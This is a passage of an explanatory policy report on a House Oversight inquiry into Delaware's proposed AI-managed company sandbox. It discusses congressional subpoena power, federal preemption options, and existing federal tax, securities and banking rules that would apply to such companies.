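Comer wrote to Governor Meyer on October 26, 2026. The House Oversight Committee said in a press release, which Targeted News Service distributed the next day, that he is investigating the initiative's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". He is also concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, according to TechSpot. He reportedly gave Delaware until November 9 to produce documents.

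Meyer's office told the news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. No later reply seems to be public, although the state may have answered privately. The letter is not unusual, since the House Oversight Committee lists letters to the governors of Washington and Oregon among those it sent in 2025.

Delaware may have few safety assessments to hand over, since no AIC exists yet. The state could still have studied questions such as how to set the minimum capital, or what would happen if an agent kept trading after the secretary of state suspended its owner. If nobody has studied these questions, legislators would benefit from knowing that before they take up the bill in 2027.

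The documents on industry involvement could reveal more. Dated emails and marked-up drafts would show when Norm Ai joined the project and which clauses, if any, it proposed. They might also show whether other companies asked for the sandbox.

Comer's complaint about a lack of transparency is less clear. He could mean the way Delaware developed the plan, which would explain his interest in industry's role. He could also mean the draft's exemption from the state's open records law, the feature Quinn singled out in November. The exemption covers what applicants and participants give to regulators, so even if it were already law, it wouldn't cover most papers about how the bill was written.

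### Comer's objection and Suleyman's

Comer's letter came before Suleyman's statement, so the statement can't have prompted the inquiry. It is unknown whether the letter prompted Suleyman to speak. Comer's reported concerns are mainly about who pays and who gets to see what is going on, while Suleyman's published views suggest that he cares most about people keeping control. Comer's reported concerns also don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or might believe they have rights.

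An amendment could therefore satisfy Comer but not Suleyman. Suppose the next version of the bill required the coffee company to carry $5 million of insurance and publish every accident report. The office workers with nut allergies would probably get their $3 million, and anyone could read about what went wrong, which would address much of Comer's complaint. But an AI agent would still choose and ship the coffee without routine supervision, which is probably what Suleyman dislikes.

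If the bill instead required a person to approve every shipment but left the liability rules alone, Suleyman would have less to object to. But if that person missed the hazelnut, the owner might still keep years of profits while the injured workers shared whatever the company had left.

Their concerns overlap. Officials can't stop an agent if they don't know what it is doing, so more openness would also help with control. And "potential for harm" is broad enough to include an agent that nobody can stop.

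### Can a committee make a governor answer?

Comer's letter is a request, which Meyer can decline without legal penalty. The committee could also issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The committee's rules let the chair do this without a vote, but there is no sign that Comer has.

Congress can compel people to provide information it needs to make laws, as the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). It can't investigate simply to expose or punish someone. Comer's warning that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation therefore supplies the legislative purpose he would need if he had to defend a subpoena in court. House rules also give his committee responsibility for relations between the federal government and the states.

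Courts haven't settled whether a congressional committee can force a governor to comply. In 1960 a House subcommittee demanded internal records from the Port of New York Authority, which New York and New Jersey had created with Congress's consent. The two states' governors told its director, Austin Tobin, to withhold many of the records, and a court convicted him of contempt of Congress. An appeals court reversed the conviction in *Tobin v. United States* (1962). It held that the House hadn't clearly authorized such a broad demand, so it avoided deciding how far Congress can investigate an agency that states run.

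A later case, *Printz v. United States* (1997), gives Meyer another argument. The Supreme Court held that Congress can't make state officers carry out a federal program, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. But the court left open whether Congress can require states merely to provide information, which is all Comer wants.

A committee has a stronger claim when a state has spent federal money. In September 2024 the House Education Committee subpoenaed Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, over fraud in a federally funded meals program. Delaware doesn't appear to be using federal money for its sandbox.

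Enforcing a subpoena would also take time. If Meyer refused to comply, the full House would have to vote to hold him in contempt, and the Justice Department would then decide whether to prosecute. The House could sue him instead, but such lawsuits can last for years.

Comer might get further by asking the companies involved. A private firm such as Norm Ai can't claim the constitutional protections of a state, and it should have its own copies of whatever it exchanged with Delaware's officials. Some of those documents might contain confidential legal advice, but congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege.

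The committee can't order Delaware to withdraw the bill, delay it or rewrite a clause. Only the state's legislators can do that, though the governor could veto whatever they pass.

### A new chairman in January

Comer will lose control of the inquiry because of the November elections. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on January 3, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Two days after the election, PBS News' *Rep. Garcia says voters gave Democrats a mandate to pursue accountability* (2026) reported that Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, was expected to chair the Oversight Committee. The committee's Democrats already call him the incoming chairman in their *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026).

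Any subpoena that Comer issued before then would expire with the current Congress, and Garcia would have to decide whether to reissue it. Comer could still write letters as a minority member, but he couldn't compel replies. Delaware's legislature convenes on January 12, so he will have lost the chair before legislators can debate the bill.

Garcia might not want to pursue the case. Meyer is a fellow Democrat, and the new majority has other plans. In the latest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker, from late November, members of both parties demand answers about the chipmaker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But many Democrats dislike the kind of company form that limits what owners owe to injured people, and Garcia could take up Comer's questions on liability without the rest of his inquiry.

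### Could Congress override Delaware's law?

States write company law by tradition, but the Constitution doesn't reserve that power to them. Congress can regulate trade between the states, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress could clearly regulate an AIC that bought coffee beans from abroad and sold them to offices in several states.

Congress has overridden state company law before, usually for a limited purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, bars public companies from making most personal loans to their directors and executives, which Delaware's corporation statute allows. The Corporate Transparency Act's disclosure rules are a closer precedent because they applied to millions of small private firms. A federal judge in Alabama held in March 2024 that Congress had no power to pass the act, but an appeals court reversed that decision in December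 2025.

Whether a federal ban would survive in court would depend partly on its wording. In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorizing betting on sports. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal law in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) because Congress can't tell a state legislature what laws to pass. A federal law saying "no state may authorize an AI agent to manage a company" would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could reach nearly the same result by prohibiting businesses from having an AI agent as manager, since that rule would apply to private parties and not to legislatures.

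A ban is only one option. The table applies four possible federal rules to the coffee company and its $3 million accident.

| Federal rule | Effect on the coffee company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agent may be a manager | The owner would have to appoint a person | The person could approve everything unread |
| Owners must pay for injuries that an AI-managed business causes | The owner would owe whatever the company couldn't pay | The owner might be an LLC with little money |
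| AI-managed businesses must carry insurance | An insurer would pay, up to the policy's limit | Insurers might refuse to cover some businesses |
| AI-managed businesses must join a public register | Suppliers and customers could look it up | It wouldn't pay for the injuries |

The ban comes closest to Suleyman's concern, and the other three options come closer to Comer's. If Congress wanted to make owners pay, it would have to be explicit. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a federal pollution cleanup law hadn't removed a parent company's ordinary protection from liability for its subsidiary's actions, because Congress hadn't written that into the statute. A parent that ran the polluting plant itself could still be liable.

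A federal rule would have a large advantage over anything Delaware could do alone, because it could also cover an ordinary Wyoming LLC that let software make its decisions. But Congress would have to define an AI-managed business by who makes its decisions rather than by what the state calls it, and that definition would be as hard to write as a Delaware restriction.

In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but warned that the process might not be quick. So Delaware's sandbox could open, run its 30 months and close before a federal law took effect.

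### Federal rules that already apply

Several existing federal rules would require an AIC to involve a human. Under Treasury rules, a company with a single owner is normally ignored for federal income tax unless it chooses otherwise, so the coffee company's profits would go on its owner's tax return. To hire drivers, the company would also need an employer identification number, and the Internal Revenue Service requires most applicants to name a human being as the "responsible party".

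Payroll taxes could make someone personally liable despite the draft's liability shield. Suppose the agent withheld $20,000 in tax from the drivers' wages and spent it on beans. The IRS can collect withheld taxes personally from anyone who had a duty to pay them to the government and willfully didn't. In an ordinary business, that is often a manager or a finance officer. At an AIC, it might be someone on the owner's staff who controlled the bank account and ignored warnings that the tax was unpaid. If no person knew or had reason to suspect this, the IRS might be able to pursue only the company.

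Securities law would matter less at first, because an AIC has exactly one member and so can't sell shares to the public. But its owner could raise money by selling stakes in itself. Under *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), an investment contract counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The stakes would probably meet that test even if software did the work, because investors would be relying on the sellers' choice of software. The sellers would then have to register the offering or qualify for an exemption, and they couldn't mislead investors about how well the software performed.

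The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed corporation must personally certify its financial reports and certify that they have controls to bring them important information from the companies it owns. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison, so a listed corporation that owned an AIC would have good reason to check the AIC's accounts, whatever the Delaware draft requires.

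A bank must identify someone who manages the company, which is hard to do for an AIC because its manager isn't a person. A bank might accept an officer of the owner. The Treasury could settle the question without waiting for Congress, either by confirming that such an officer qualifies or by requiring someone with real authority over the agent. Requiring someone with that authority would in effect put a human in charge of every AIC that wanted a bank account.

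Otherwise, these rules mostly give the government a person to contact or blame. They wouldn't require anyone to review the agent's orders before it placed them.

### The wider dispute over state AI laws

Comer's inquiry is part of a dispute about whether states or the federal government should make the rules for AI, but the dispute is usually about states that restrict AI. California is the most common target. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), the record of a September 2025 hearing, is subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In 2025 the Republican majority in the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

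President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same things with an executive order, which he signed on December 11, 2025. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on the courts, on the conditions Congress has attached to the money, and on whether states give in. Congress has kept gathering information. In February 2026 two Republican chairmen asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, for a comprehensive review of federal and state AI laws, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*.

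Delaware's proposal would permit more than existing law does, so it is an unlikely target for the executive order. The order also lets the Commerce Department identify state laws that promote AI innovation, and the department could include the AIC. Comer, a Republican, is warning of federal limits on a state experiment that the president, also a Republican, might welcome.

His position is less inconsistent than it looks. Critics of California's laws complain that one large state can set rules for the whole country, because AI developers can't afford to stay out of its market. Delaware has similar influence through its company law. Someone who thinks one state shouldn't make national AI policy can object to both California's laws and Delaware's proposal.

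Delaware legislators have also sought to regulate AI. In May 2026, the state's House passed two bills to protect consumers from fraud and deception involving AI, according to the Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Bills to Increase Transparency* (2026). A federal ban on state AI rules could block laws like those without affecting the AIC. The ban that the U.S. House passed in 2025 exempted state laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. Under that wording, Delaware could probably have allowed AI-managed companies, while Ohio might have been unable to enforce a law that singled them out for stricter treatment.
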